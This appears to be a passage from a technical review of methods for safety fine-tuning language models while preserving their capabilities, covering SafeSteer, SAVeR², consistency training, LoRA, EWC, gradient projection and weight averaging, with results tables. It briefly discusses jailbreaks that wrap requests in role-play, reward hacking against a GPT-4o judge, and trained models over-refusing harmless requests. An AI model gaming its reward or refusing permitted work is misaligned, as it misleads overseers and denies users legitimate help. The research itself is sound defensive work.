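SafeSteer barely changed capability, but these models were already fairly safe and the two Llama models gained little. The strongest competitor was BFPO, which trains on preferences between answers and used a far larger dataset. BFPO left both Qwen models slightly more capable but less safe than SafeSteer did. It made Llama-3-8B safer, with an attack success rate of 2.49 per cent and almost the same capability. MoCAN made Llama-3.2-3B safer than SafeSteer did but reduced its capability to 57.79.

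Temperature also matters. At temperature 1, where the model samples from its full probability distribution, SafeSteer lowered Llama-3.2-3B's capability score from 60.08 to 55.63 and its maths score from 35.4 to 23.8 per cent. The most likely tokens had changed little, but the rest of the distribution had evidently shifted enough to make long solutions fail more often.

Applying the loss to the whole vocabulary instead of 50 tokens reduced the average maths and coding score on Llama-3.2-3B from 44.92 to 41.05 at temperature 0. Putting the teacher first in the KL term reduced it to 41.25. Li and colleagues also rescaled the probabilities of the 50 tokens to add up to 1, which made three of the four models safer but lowered capability on all four, by up to 4.76 points.

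The method of choosing tokens was critical for Llama-3-8B. When the original model, rather than the steered teacher, wrote the answers used to choose them, the selected tokens were mostly line breaks. Training then raised the success rate on one set of harmful prompts from 1 to 75 per cent.

Unlike the teacher, the student did not learn to refuse everything. It refused 1.2 to 4.0 per cent of ordinary requests, compared with 1.4 to 2.2 per cent for the original models. However, the test contains everyday questions, so it provides little evidence about how the student handles harmless requests that sound dangerous.

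### Rewarding safe reasoning

Reinforcement learning can train on a score for the whole response, without a teacher's probabilities. SAVeR², by Sun, Liu and colleagues, applies this to reasoning models, which may write harmful details in their reasoning even when they refuse in the final answer. It starts with supervised fine-tuning on 100 prompts paired with safety reasoning from a stronger model, so this first step doesn't use the model's own samples.

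The model then answers each candidate training prompt several times. The method discards prompts on which the model already does well and favours those of medium difficulty, which produce both good and bad answers. With randomly chosen prompts, the training reward did not settle.

In the main stage, GRPO uses the four safety scores, which measure whether a response recognises the danger, offers useful advice, avoids harmful content throughout, and keeps its answer consistent with its reasoning. GPT-4o assigns the scores, using guidelines that another language model wrote for each prompt. The training also includes maths and coding problems, as well as harmless prompts for which the model is rewarded for answering helpfully.

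SAVeR² also adjusts the gradients when safety and reasoning conflict. Let g_s and g_r be the gradients of the safety and reasoning losses. If their dot product is negative, the safety step would raise the reasoning loss, so the method replaces g_s with

$$\tilde g_s = g_s-\frac{g_s\cdot g_r}{\|g_r\|^2}\,g_r$$

For a model with two weights, suppose the reasoning gradient is g_r = (1, 0) and the safety gradient is g_s = (−2, 3). Their dot product is −2, and the correction removes the part of g_s that would have harmed reasoning, leaving (0, 3). This protects reasoning only for small steps and only to the extent that the reasoning problems in the batch represent the skills that matter.

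Sun and colleagues tested three sizes of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen. The GRPO rows below use a single reward for whether the response is safe. STAR-1 refers to supervised fine-tuning on the dataset of that name. Safety is the average of eight scores, and capability is the average of five tests of maths, code and knowledge.

| Size | Training | Safety | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 30.98 | 45.94 |
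| | STAR-1 | 78.23 | 43.45 |
| | GRPO | 79.16 | 44.21 |
| | SAVeR² | 82.66 | 47.39 |
| 7B | None | 44.03 | 65.50 |
| | STAR-1 | 82.77 | 61.46 |
| | GRPO | 78.65 | 61.75 |
| | SAVeR² | 92.80 | 64.82 |
| 14B | None | 60.80 | 73.35 |
| | STAR-1 | 87.22 | 68.70 |
| | GRPO | 82.07 | 72.49 |
| | SAVeR² | 94.28 | 73.84 |

The safety score for the untrained 14B model is the mean of its eight listed results; the paper prints 65.80.

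SAVeR² was the safest method at every model size, and its average capability either improved or stayed within one point of the original model's. The GRPO results only partly agree with *RL's Razor*. At 14B, GRPO lost less than one point of capability, while STAR-1 lost almost five. At 7B, GRPO lost 3.75 points and STAR-1 lost about four, and GRPO also improved safety less. Training on the model's own samples was therefore not enough to prevent the capability loss at 7B.

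Ablations on the 7B model show which components give SAVeR² its advantage. Removing the reasoning problems lowered its score on MATH500 from 93.06 to 90.60 per cent and on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, from 33.73 to 30.13. Removing the gradient correction lowered the scores to 90.60 and 32.53. Even with the full method, the LiveCodeBench score was six points below the original model's 39.76. Removing the reward for avoiding harmful content hurt safety most, cutting the share of safe responses to WildJailbreak prompts from 98.4 to 66.4 per cent.

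Sun and colleagues also applied the method to the full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion weights. Its score for recognising danger in its reasoning rose from 37.98 to 72.99, and its MMLU score fell from 86.63 to 85.29.

### Matching the answer to a clean prompt

A model that refuses a harmful request may comply when an attacker wraps the request in irrelevant text, such as a fictional role for the model to play. A model may also be sycophantic, agreeing with an opinion the user has mentioned even when it would otherwise answer differently. In both cases, the model already gives a better answer to a clean version of the prompt, without the irrelevant text or the opinion.

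*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) uses the clean answer as the training target. For a clean prompt x and a manipulated version x′, the model first answers x. Training then makes that answer y more likely in response to x′:

$$L(\theta)=-\log q_\theta(y\mid x')$$

This output-level method is called Bias-augmented Consistency Training. A second version, Activation Consistency Training, makes the model's internal activations on the two prompts more alike. The output-level method defended better against jailbreaks, but matching activations had almost no effect on refusals of harmless requests. A developer might therefore choose between them based on whether jailbreaks or unnecessary refusals are the worse problem.

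DART did the same with attacked images. If the model refuses a harmful request when it is asked plainly, that refusal can be the training target for the same request wrapped in a jailbreak prompt. A plain harmful request has no clean version to copy from.

Generating fresh targets also avoids stale data. Developers often reuse safety answers from an older model, which may reason less well or follow an outdated safety policy. Fine-tuning a new model on those answers teaches it the old model's weaknesses along with the refusals. In consistency training, the targets come from the current model, so they reflect its improvements, and nobody has to write a separate set of refusals.

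### The limits of self-generated data

Reinforcement learning can't reward an answer that the model never gives. Suppose a model refuses a request once in 10,000 times and GRPO samples 64 answers. The chance that the group contains a refusal is about 0.6 per cent. Otherwise every answer gets a safety reward of 0, none is better than the average, and the model learns nothing from that prompt. The formula for the closest safe policy also fails if the model never gives a safe answer, because p(S) is then zero and −ln p(S) is infinite.

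The methods above deal with this by bringing in behaviour from another source. SAVeR² starts with another model's reasoning, and DGR rewrites answers from an existing dataset. SafeSteer's student can learn refusal words even while writing a harmful answer, because the teacher gives probabilities at every position. But the teacher is the original model with added steering, so Li and colleagues expect the method to work only for models that can already refuse, not for models that have only been pretrained.

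Self-generated answers also preserve the model's errors. If a model gives bad medical advice in response to a clean prompt, consistency training makes it give the same advice in response to the manipulated one. Checking final results can remove wrong answers to maths problems, but not solutions that reach the right number through faulty steps. Safety answers are harder to check, and rewriting can weaken them, as in de la Fuente and Conmy's animal-welfare experiment.

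Using a reward also adds the risk of reward hacking, since training will favour anything that scores well. Sun and colleagues argue that a single score for a whole response encourages this, because it doesn't separate safe reasoning from a safe-looking answer. Their four scores make reward hacking harder. However, despite the name "verifiable rewards", the safety scores are still judgements by a language model, GPT-4o, and a model could learn to write risk assessments that GPT-4o scores highly.

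The simplest way for a model to score well on harmful prompts is to refuse too much. The 7B model refused 4.67 per cent of harmless requests across three tests before training with SAVeR², and 47.67 per cent after training without the rewards for answering harmless prompts. Adding those rewards reduced the rate to 22.33 per cent, still almost five times the original, but also lowered the average safety score on two tests from 98.99 to 96.05. The model trained with the rewards still refused 39 per cent of harmless requests from FalseReject, the dataset that also supplied the harmless training prompts.

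## Restricting which weights change

Even with better training answers, fine-tuning can change every weight, so a developer may also want to limit the changes. The simplest methods make each training step smaller or reduce the number of ways a weight matrix can change, without using any information about the model's old abilities. More targeted methods use ordinary data to find the weights, or the directions of change, on which those abilities depend.

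### A smaller learning rate

The simplest restriction is a smaller learning rate. The KL divergence on nominal inputs grows roughly with the square of the distance the weights move, so halving that distance cuts the divergence to about a quarter. Suppose training moves the weights by 0.2, which lowers the safety loss by 0.4 and raises the divergence by 0.04. Half the learning rate over the same number of steps would move them by about 0.1, lowering the safety loss by 0.2 and raising the divergence by only 0.01. Doubling the number of steps would return both changes to their original size, so a smaller rate mainly helps when the original one moved the weights further than the new behaviour required.

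Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, studied models fine-tuned for specialised domains rather than for safety. A smaller learning rate kept performance in the new domain comparable and substantially reduced the loss of general ability, though it did not always eliminate it. They also tried LoRA, model averaging and other methods, including their own, TALR, which gives hard tokens less weight in the training loss. TALR best balanced domain performance and general ability, but no method eliminated the trade-off. De la Fuente and Conmy had some success with a similar idea, leaving the least probable tokens out of the training loss.

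How small a step must be also depends on the model. *HyperRepair* (2026) cites evidence that longer pretraining can make a model more sensitive to weight changes. A method that outperforms plain fine-tuning at a single learning rate may therefore be no better than plain fine-tuning with smaller steps.

### Low-rank updates

LoRA freezes each weight matrix W and trains an addition to it:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

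If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The constant α scales the addition, and the rank r limits the number of independent directions in it. At rank 1, the addition to a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has 8,192 adjustable numbers instead of 16.8 million. This addition responds to one direction in the layer's input and adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the output.

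Refusal may need little more than this, since earlier research found that a single direction in a model's activations can control it. Full fine-tuning changes more. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) found that full fine-tuning of a 14-billion-weight model produced a change in most layers with a stable rank (roughly, the number of directions that carry most of the change) of about 40 to 100.

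They then trained three DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion weights, on DirectRefusal, the short refusals that damaged reasoning so much in Huang and colleagues' experiments. Full fine-tuning made five passes through the data, while LoRA made ten, at rank 1 and only in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. LoRA made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did and kept their scores in maths, science and coding close to the originals, apart from slight drops for the 14B model on coding and the 8B model on AIME. Both methods used the same refusals, so training on short refusals need not reduce reasoning as much as it did under full fine-tuning. However, the safety tests left out jailbreaks, and the reasoning tests don't measure over-refusal.

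In the 14B model, higher ranks did not clearly help. Updating only the up-projection, the matrix that expands a feed-forward layer's input, often worked as well as updating the whole layer and did better on coding. Updating only 16 middle layers of the 48 matched updating all of them on AIME and GPQA, while updating early or late layers instead did worse.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman explain these results with a linear model that has learned a base task and then learns a new one that depends on different features. Full fine-tuning forgets the base task completely. With LoRA, if the new task needs rank r₀ and the developer chooses a higher rank r, the base-task loss is at most about

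$$C\,\frac{r-r_0}{D}$$

Here C is the loss from always predicting zero, and D is the stable rank of the base task, a measure of its complexity. With three unneeded ranks, the limit is 2.5 per cent of C when D = 118.5 and 19 per cent when D = 15.5. LoRA should therefore work best when the new behaviour is simple and the old ability is complex. Consistent with this, LoRA gave no useful trade-off when Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct to refuse and tested how well it still followed instructions, plausibly a simpler ability than reasoning. But the reason may instead be that this model was much smaller than the others.

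Larger instruction-tuned models have also done badly with LoRA. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun and colleagues used LoRA as a baseline on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, training the model first on safe answers and then on preferences between pairs of answers. Its score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, fell from 64.33 to 51.94 with full fine-tuning and to 29.39 with LoRA. The LoRA version was slightly safer on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, but that hardly explains the difference. A low rank limits how many directions a matrix can change in, but not how far it can move in them. LoRA also learns unfamiliar domains less well than full fine-tuning does, according to *Finetune Once* (2025).

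### Elastic weight consolidation

Neither a small learning rate nor LoRA distinguishes weights that matter for ordinary work from weights that don't. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, does so with a penalty:

$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{safe}}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^{0})^2$$

Here θᵢ⁰ is the value of weight i in the reference model, and Fᵢ, its Fisher information, measures how strongly the weight affects nominal outputs. To estimate Fᵢ, a developer has the reference model answer ordinary prompts, computes the gradient of each answer's log probability with respect to the weight, and averages the squared gradients. With λ = 1, moving a weight by 0.1 adds 0.05 to the penalty if Fᵢ is 10 but only 0.0005 if Fᵢ is 0.1. Safety training can therefore make large changes to weights that have little effect on ordinary outputs.

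EWC approximates the distillation penalty. For a small weight change Δ, the KL divergence from the reference model is about ½ΔᵀFΔ, where F is a matrix with an entry for every pair of weights. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, use this approximation to measure lost skills. For a model with 7 billion weights, F would have 49 billion billion entries, so EWC keeps only the diagonal, which has one entry per weight.

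The diagonal leaves out interactions between weights. Suppose the output depends only on the sum of two weights, each with F = 10. Raising one by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 doesn't change the output, but the EWC penalty is 0.1. Raising both by 0.1 causes a divergence of 0.2, but the penalty is still 0.1. Once the F values have been estimated, however, EWC needs no ordinary data, only the old weights and one F value for each. It is unclear how well EWC works for safety fine-tuning, since neither of the two main projection studies below compares its method with EWC.

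### Freezing the attention heads in conflict

A developer can also freeze the parts of a model where safety training would do the most harm. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, looked for these parts among the attention heads, the components that bring information from other tokens into the processing of the current one. Their method, CAST, gives every head h a conflict score before safety training begins:

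$$C(h)=\frac{1-\cos(g_s,g_u)}{2}\;e^{\,G_h-S_h}$$

The vectors g_s and g_u are the gradients of the safety loss and the ordinary loss with respect to that head's weights. The fraction is 0 when they point in the same direction and 1 when they point in opposite directions. Cai and colleagues find G and S by switching the head off and measuring the changes in accuracy on ordinary questions and in refusal of harmful ones. They convert each change into a rank between 0 and 1 among all heads.

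Suppose a head has a gradient cosine of −0.5 and ranks of 0.9 for ordinary accuracy and 0.2 for refusal. Its score is 0.75 × e^0.7, or about 1.51. A head with a cosine of 0.2 and ranks of 0.3 and 0.8 scores 0.4 × e^−0.5, or about 0.24. CAST would be much more likely to update the second head, because it trains the lowest-scoring quarter of heads and freezes the rest.

The scores came from 500 MMLU questions and 500 harmful prompts. Training then used 10,000 prompts, half harmful and half harmless. It applied rank-32 LoRA updates to the heads' query matrices, which help determine how much each head attends to each token. In the table, capability is the average score on two knowledge tests and two maths tests, and safety is the average share of harmful prompts that the model resisted.

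| Heads updated | Llama-3.1-8B, capability | Llama-3.1-8B, safety | Qwen2.5-7B, capability | Qwen2.5-7B, safety | Mistral-7B, capability | Mistral-7B, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1 | 67.2 | 76.9 | 57.3 | 35.5 | 50.1 |
| All | 36.8 | 90.6 | 49.9 | 88.7 | 26.1 | 73.0 |
| Random quarter | 57.8 | 94.4 | 70.5 | 78.6 | 30.9 | 66.1 |
| Highest-conflict quarter | 56.0 | 91.8 | 54.8 | 77.3 | 19.3 | 70.2 |
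| Lowest-conflict quarter | 61.3 | 92.6 | 73.3 | 81.5 | 32.5 | 65.1 |

Updating all attention heads lowered Llama's capability by 29.3 points, while updating only the lowest-conflict quarter lowered it by 4.8. Most of this 24.5-point difference came from changing fewer heads, since updating a random quarter already reduced the loss by 21 points. Choosing heads by conflict reduced it by a further 3.5 points on Llama, 2.8 on Qwen and 1.7 on Mistral, but the random quarter was slightly safer than the chosen one on Llama and Mistral. Updating all heads gave the most safety on Qwen and Mistral, so part of the reduction in capability loss on those two models may reflect weaker safety training.

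The score identifies heads to avoid. On Qwen, updating the highest-conflict quarter of heads reduced capability by 18.5 points more than updating the lowest-conflict quarter, and improved safety less. Much of the damage was in maths. Updating all heads lowered Llama's GSM8K score from 87.4 to 20.8 per cent. In one example, the damaged model gave a wrong answer to a simple problem without showing working, while the CAST model worked through it correctly. This fits the suspicion that safety training can teach a model to skip its reasoning.

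Cai and colleagues examined only query matrices and computed the scores once, although conflicts may shift during training. Scoring one head with 100 samples takes about a minute, so scoring all 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B would take about 17 hours on one processor.

### Projecting the safety gradient

Freezing a head blocks useful changes to it along with harmful ones. Gradient projection, which SAVeR² uses when safety and reasoning conflict, can update every weight and removes only the part of each safety step that would affect a chosen ability. For a model with two weights, it works like this:

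1. Compute the safety gradient on a batch of safety examples. Suppose it is (3, 1).
2. Compute the capability gradient on ordinary examples. Suppose it points along (1, 1). Divide it by its length to get u = (1, 1)/√2.
3. Find the part of the safety gradient that lies along u. The dot product is 4/√2, and multiplying it by u gives (2, 2).
4. Subtract that part, which leaves (3, 1) − (2, 2) = (1, −1), and take a gradient step with the result.

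The dot product of (1, −1) and (1, 1) is zero, so a very small step leaves the capability loss unchanged. However, safety training is slower. With learning rate η, each step would lower the safety loss by about 10η using the original gradient, but lowers it by about 2η using the projected one.

In this example, the original safety step would also have lowered the capability loss, because the two gradients have a positive dot product. Full projection removes that benefit, just as it would remove harm. SAVeR² would leave (3, 1) unchanged because the gradients don't conflict.

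Adam, a common optimiser, rescales the gradient of each weight separately, which can undo the projection. If it halved the second number in (1, −1), the result would be (1, −0.5), whose dot product with (1, 1) is no longer zero.

Cai and colleagues tested PCGrad, an existing method that projects conflicting gradients, on all heads. Llama's capability rose from 36.8 to 59.7, and its safety fell by less than a point. Qwen's capability rose from 49.9 to 74.1, but its safety fell from 88.7 to 77.0. Applying PCGrad to only the lowest-conflict quarter of heads raised Llama's capability further, to 64.8. Qwen's capability was the same as with PCGrad on all heads, and its safety was 3.3 points higher.

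### Protecting a few gradient directions

Sun and colleagues built their method, Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Safety Alignment (OGPSA), on full projection. They computed one capability gradient on UltraFeedback, a dataset of helpful answers, and another on HaluEval, which concerns truthfulness. The two may overlap, so OGPSA keeps the first, removes its component from the second, and scales both to length 1. With u₁ and u₂ as the resulting directions, the safety gradient g becomes

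$$\tilde g = g-(g\cdot u_1)\,u_1-(g\cdot u_2)\,u_2$$

The directions change as the model changes, so OGPSA recomputes them every 30 steps in supervised fine-tuning and every 5 steps in preference training. In the preference experiments, 100 to 200 ordinary examples per direction were enough, while the replay baseline used 10,000.

The table shows results from supervised fine-tuning on 10,000 safety examples. StrongREJECT and WildChat measure how safely a model responds to harmful prompts. SimpleQA contains short factual questions, and AdvGLUE tests language understanding on deliberately altered text.

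| Model | Training | StrongREJECT | WildChat | SimpleQA | IFEval | AdvGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 44.83 | 16.00 | 3.33 | 64.33 | 77.55 |
| | Safety data only | 90.48 | 64.20 | 0.79 | 57.30 | 69.48 |
| | With replay | 70.38 | 26.60 | 3.47 | 53.42 | 75.35 |
| | With OGPSA | 87.37 | 57.60 | 3.61 | 63.03 | 69.72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 56.59 | 15.80 | 1.90 | 67.28 | 46.30 |
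| | Safety data only | 97.27 | 50.00 | 0.72 | 57.12 | 41.92 |
| | With replay | 71.38 | 14.40 | 3.54 | 58.60 | 42.52 |
| | With OGPSA | 94.81 | 47.00 | 2.88 | 60.26 | 43.59 |

OGPSA recovered 5.7 of the 7 points that Qwen had lost on IFEval, but only about 3 of the 10 that Llama had lost. This recovery came with some loss of safety in both models. Qwen's score on AdvGLUE hardly recovered, perhaps because neither protected direction represented the skill it tests. The choice of directions matters. In preference training on Qwen, protecting helpfulness alone left the SimpleQA score at 1.94 per cent, and adding the truthfulness direction raised it to 3.35 per cent.

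Replay did poorly here, especially on safety. But UltraFeedback's answers came from a mixture of other models, and de la Fuente and Conmy's results suggest that a model's own answers make better replay data. Replay also took longer (4 hours 5 minutes) than OGPSA (2 hours 56 minutes) or training on safety data alone (1 hour 49 minutes).

Sun and colleagues' headline result is less impressive than it looks. After supervised and preference training together, OGPSA raised Qwen's "average gain" from 33.98 to 42.74 per cent. This figure averages the percentage change on ten tests, so a small change on a test with a very low starting score can greatly affect it. The rise in SimpleQA from 0.53 to 3.03 per cent accounts for about 7.5 of the 8.8 points, so the separate scores in the table are better evidence.

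### Protecting the inputs to each layer

Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization (NSPO), from Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, finds protected directions from activations instead of gradients. A linear layer turns an input vector k into Wk, so changing W by Δ changes the output by Δk. If the columns of a matrix K are the layer's inputs on ordinary text, the layer's outputs on that text stay the same as long as

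$$\Delta K = 0$$

Suppose a layer has three inputs and ordinary text produces only the vectors (2, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 0). The third input is always zero for ordinary text, so training can make any change to the weights that multiply it without affecting the layer's output on that text. The same change will alter the output for a harmful prompt that makes the third input non-zero.

Real activations rarely leave a direction completely unused, so NSPO looks for directions that ordinary text hardly uses. Niu and colleagues ran the model on 1,000 samples of general instructions, maths and code, and computed the matrix KKᵀ for each layer. The eigenvalues of this matrix measure how strongly the samples use each direction. NSPO keeps the directions with eigenvalues of at most 0.0005 and removes the rest from every safety gradient. A lower threshold preserves more capability but leaves less room for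 safety training, and adding more samples has a similar effect. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) uses the same kind of projection to protect safety while a model learns a task.

Niu and colleagues trained with GRPO on about 11,000 safety examples, using a reward from an automatic safety classifier and no KL penalty. The first two scores in the table are the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded, so lower is better. BFPO is the preference-based method that was also compared with SafeSteer.

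| Model | Training | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | MMLU | GSM8K | AlpacaEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 7.50 | 34.15 | 63.79 | 75.44 | 96.15 | 13.37 |
| | BFPO | 4.16 | 29.73 | 63.98 | 78.32 | 97.20 | 13.13 |
| | NSPO | 0.18 | 16.81 | 63.64 | 76.42 | 93.23 | 13.43 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 13.83 | 41.88 | 71.71 | 81.65 | 94.35 | 24.07 |
| | BFPO | 11.33 | 34.31 | 71.72 | 83.85 | 95.22 | 24.36 |
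| | NSPO | 0.50 | 19.54 | 71.74 | 81.96 | 94.33 | 24.05 |

NSPO made both models much safer. Its largest capability loss was about three points, for Llama on AlpacaEval, which tests general instruction following. The maths samples used to build K came from GSM8K, so the GSM8K score alone is weak evidence about skills outside the protected data, but scores on MATH, a harder set of problems, also stayed within half a point of the originals. None of the seven capability tests focuses on harmless requests that sound dangerous, so over-refusal could have increased unnoticed.

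An ablation supports using the projection. With neither the projection nor a KL penalty, GRPO made the models safe but damaged their general abilities, so the low forgetting in *RL's Razor* doesn't carry over to every reward. Adding the penalty protected those abilities but severely weakened the safety training. On Llama, a training step took 85 seconds with NSPO, 108 with the penalty, and 81 with neither.

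### Curvature

Projection onto a direction perpendicular to the capability gradient prevents only first-order changes, those proportional to the length of the step. Suppose the capability gradient in the two-weight example is exactly (1, 1) and the capability loss has curvature 10 in both directions. With a step size of 0.1, the projected update moves the weights by (−0.1, 0.1). The capability loss changes by

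$$(1,1)\cdot(-0.1,\,0.1)+\tfrac12\times10\times(0.1^2+0.1^2)=0+0.1=0.1$$

The step also changes the capability gradient from (1, 1) to (0, 2). Repeating the same update raises the loss by another 0.3. Of this, 0.2 is a first-order change that recomputing the gradient would have prevented.

In Sun and colleagues' preference training experiments on Qwen, recomputing OGPSA's directions during training gave a higher SimpleQA score than keeping them fixed. The score was 3.35 per cent with updates every five steps, 2.91 per cent with updates every ten steps and 1.50 per cent with fixed directions. Fixed directions gave no protection on this test, since the score was 1.57 per cent without any projection. However, the MMLU score was highest with fixed directions.

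Recomputing the capability gradient can't help if the gradient is zero, which happens when the model's loss on an ordinary task is already at a minimum. There is then no direction to remove from the update, but moving the weights can still increase the loss because of its curvature. If the reference model wrote the ordinary answers itself, the expected gradient is exactly zero at the start of training. OGPSA gets a usable gradient because the model doesn't fit its reference texts perfectly. EWC avoids the problem by averaging squared gradients, which don't cancel out.

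NSPO is less affected by curvature. If ΔK is exactly zero in every layer and training changes nothing else, each layer passes the same values to the next, so the model's outputs on the sampled text don't change, however large the update. Performance can still drop if ordinary text makes slight use of directions below the threshold, or on ordinary text that differs from the 1,000 samples.

Curvature in the training loss can also bend the path of training towards a protected direction. Springer and colleagues studied this in models that lose their safety during harmless fine-tuning, but their argument applies to any skill. Suppose the training loss for two weights is x + xy, and a protected skill depends only on y. At (0, 0) the gradient is (1, 0), so the first step lowers x and leaves y unchanged. Once x is negative, the gradient for y is also negative, and training starts to raise y. After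 a short time t, y is about t²/2. If the skill's loss is ½λy², it rises to about λt⁴/8, so doubling the training time multiplies it by about 16.

Springer and colleagues proved a general version of this fourth-power growth. Their main proof assumes that the starting model is optimal for the skill, that the skill is sensitive to weight changes in only a few directions, and that the training gradient is initially almost perpendicular to those directions. It also assumes that the loss function is smooth, training follows the gradient continuously, and curvature pushes the path into the sensitive directions with at least a minimum strength. The result holds only early in training. When they call the loss of safety "inevitable", they mean under these conditions.

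Their experiments tested only part of the theory. For safe answers, sensitivity was indeed concentrated in a few directions. With full fine-tuning, the overlap between the weight changes and those directions mostly separated datasets that damaged safety from those that didn't, but it failed to with LoRA. They did not measure the push from curvature because it required too much computation.

The theorem also describes ordinary gradient descent, without projection. In the two-weight example, a method that removed the y component from every gradient would keep y at zero. Springer and colleagues argue that projection still fails in real models unless it follows the sensitive directions as they rotate. OGPSA's periodic updates partly address this problem.

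## Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights

Low-rank updates and gradient projection limit what training can change. Weight averaging leaves training alone and then moves the finished model part of the way back towards the reference model. If θ₀ is the reference model's weights and θ₁ the fine-tuned model's, the averaged model has the weights

$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_1$$

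With α = 0.7, for example, a weight that training raised from 0.20 to 0.30 becomes 0.27. The procedure has four steps:

1. Fine-tune the model once and keep a copy of the reference weights.
2. Build averaged models for several values of α between 0 and 1.
3. Measure the safety and nominal performance of each.
4. Choose the value that gives the best acceptable combination.

Trying another value of α requires only an evaluation, whereas trying another value of λ in a penalty requires retraining. The averaged model is also no larger or slower than the original.

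### Why a midpoint can beat both ends

Suppose a model has a single weight θ, a preservation loss of θ², and a safety loss of (θ − 1)². The reference model has θ = 0 and the fine-tuned model has θ = 1.

| θ | Preservation loss | Safety loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The original and fine-tuned weights each have a loss of 1 on one of the goals, while their midpoint has a loss of 0.25 on both. Sending half of all requests to each model at random would give an average loss of 0.5 on each goal. The midpoint does better because both losses curve upwards, so moving halfway back to the original weights removes three quarters of the preservation loss.

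With one weight, the penalty form gives the same set of models as averaging, since adding a penalty of λθ² leads to θ = 1/(1 + λ). With more weights, averaging can do worse. Suppose the safety loss is (x − 1)² + (y − 1)² and the preservation loss is x², so changing y doesn't affect preservation. Fine-tuning ends at (1, 1), and averaging with α = 0.5 gives (0.5, 0.5), with a preservation loss of 0.25 and a safety loss of 0.5. The penalty form with λ = 1 gives (0.5, 1), which has the same preservation loss but a safety loss of 0.25. Averaging does worse here because it also halves the change in y, which raises the safety loss without reducing the preservation loss.

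### Barriers between models

Averaging the weights of two good models can produce a useless one, because a neural network's loss is not convex in its weights. For example, a network that multiplies its input by two weights, u and v, reproduces the input exactly when the weights are (1, 1) or (−1, −1). The average of those weights is (0, 0), which makes the output zero for every input.

Averaging works only if no such barrier of high loss lies on the straight line between the two sets of weights. A practical test is whether accuracy at every α is at least

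$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{Acc}(\theta_0)+\alpha\,\mathrm{Acc}(\theta_1)$$

which is the accuracy from picking one of the two models at random in those proportions. The test has to hold for both goals.

Networks that started from different random weights usually fail this test badly, and their average may do no better than guessing. A fine-tuned model and its reference model usually pass because they share a starting point, but a long or aggressive training run could move the weights across a loss barrier. Averaging also makes little sense if fine-tuning added a new output layer, because the reference model has no trained counterpart to average it with.

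### WiSE-FT and image models

In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a large version of CLIP on ImageNet and averaged its weights with those of the original model, a method they named WiSE-FT. The fine-tuning risked weakening the model's ability to recognise the same kinds of objects in other images, such as sketches and paintings. The work did not involve safety training and is now mainly of historical interest.

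| Model | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Average accuracy on five other image sets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.6 | 73.4 |
| Fine-tuned CLIP | 86.2 | 68.6 |
| Average, α = 0.5 | 86.8 | 76.9 |

The averaged model did better than both the original and the fine-tuned model on both measures. Wortsman and colleagues found a likely reason by studying a simpler case, in which fine-tuning changed only the final layer. Averaging the weights is then the same as averaging the two models' output scores. The models made different mistakes, and each was generally more confident on the kind of image it handled better, so the averaged scores tended to favor its answer.

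Averaging also made the learning rate less important. Two learning rates gave ImageNet accuracies only 0.3 points apart, but their accuracies on the other image sets differed by as much as 8 points. A developer who checked only ImageNet could easily have chosen the worse rate.

These results are about natural changes in images, not adversarial attacks. The original CLIP has almost no accuracy under attack, so it has no similar robustness to add when its weights are averaged with those of an adversarially trained encoder.

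### Language models and mixing by layer

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, applied averaging to OpenLLaMA-3B, also an older model. They had the model generate 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, trained it on the answer to each prompt that a reward model scored highest, and repeated this with new prompts. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension declined. Common-sense question answering improved at first and then declined too.

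Averaging the weights from before and after this fine-tuning gave a better Pareto frontier than nearly all the alternatives, including early stopping, LoRA, distillation and penalties on weight changes. It also beat a KL penalty in a separate comparison. Replaying pretraining data worked better than averaging on reading comprehension but worse on common sense and translation. The largest replay set was four times the size of the alignment data but only about a thousandth of the pretraining data, so it may have contained few examples of some skills.

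The comparison is less favourable to averaging than it first appears, because it used weak versions of some of the alternatives. The distillation penalty used the squared difference between output probabilities, which did much worse than KL divergence in the PMG-AFT experiments on CLIP. Replay used pretraining text, whereas de la Fuente and Conmy got good results by replaying the model's own answers.

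Lin and colleagues also divided the model's 26 layers into three blocks and averaged one block at a time. Averaging only the first eight layers improved both the reward and the ordinary tasks. They explain this with a simplified model in which each parent relies on n weak features, of which n₀ are the same for both. When the two tasks are alike, averaging strengthens the useful signal relative to the noise by a factor of

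$$\sqrt{\frac{2n}{n+n_0}}$$

The factor is √2 when the parents use entirely different features and 1 when they use the same ones. It resembles the gain from averaging two independent measurements. Early layers represent words in ways that both alignment and ordinary tasks need, so averaging those layers should help most.

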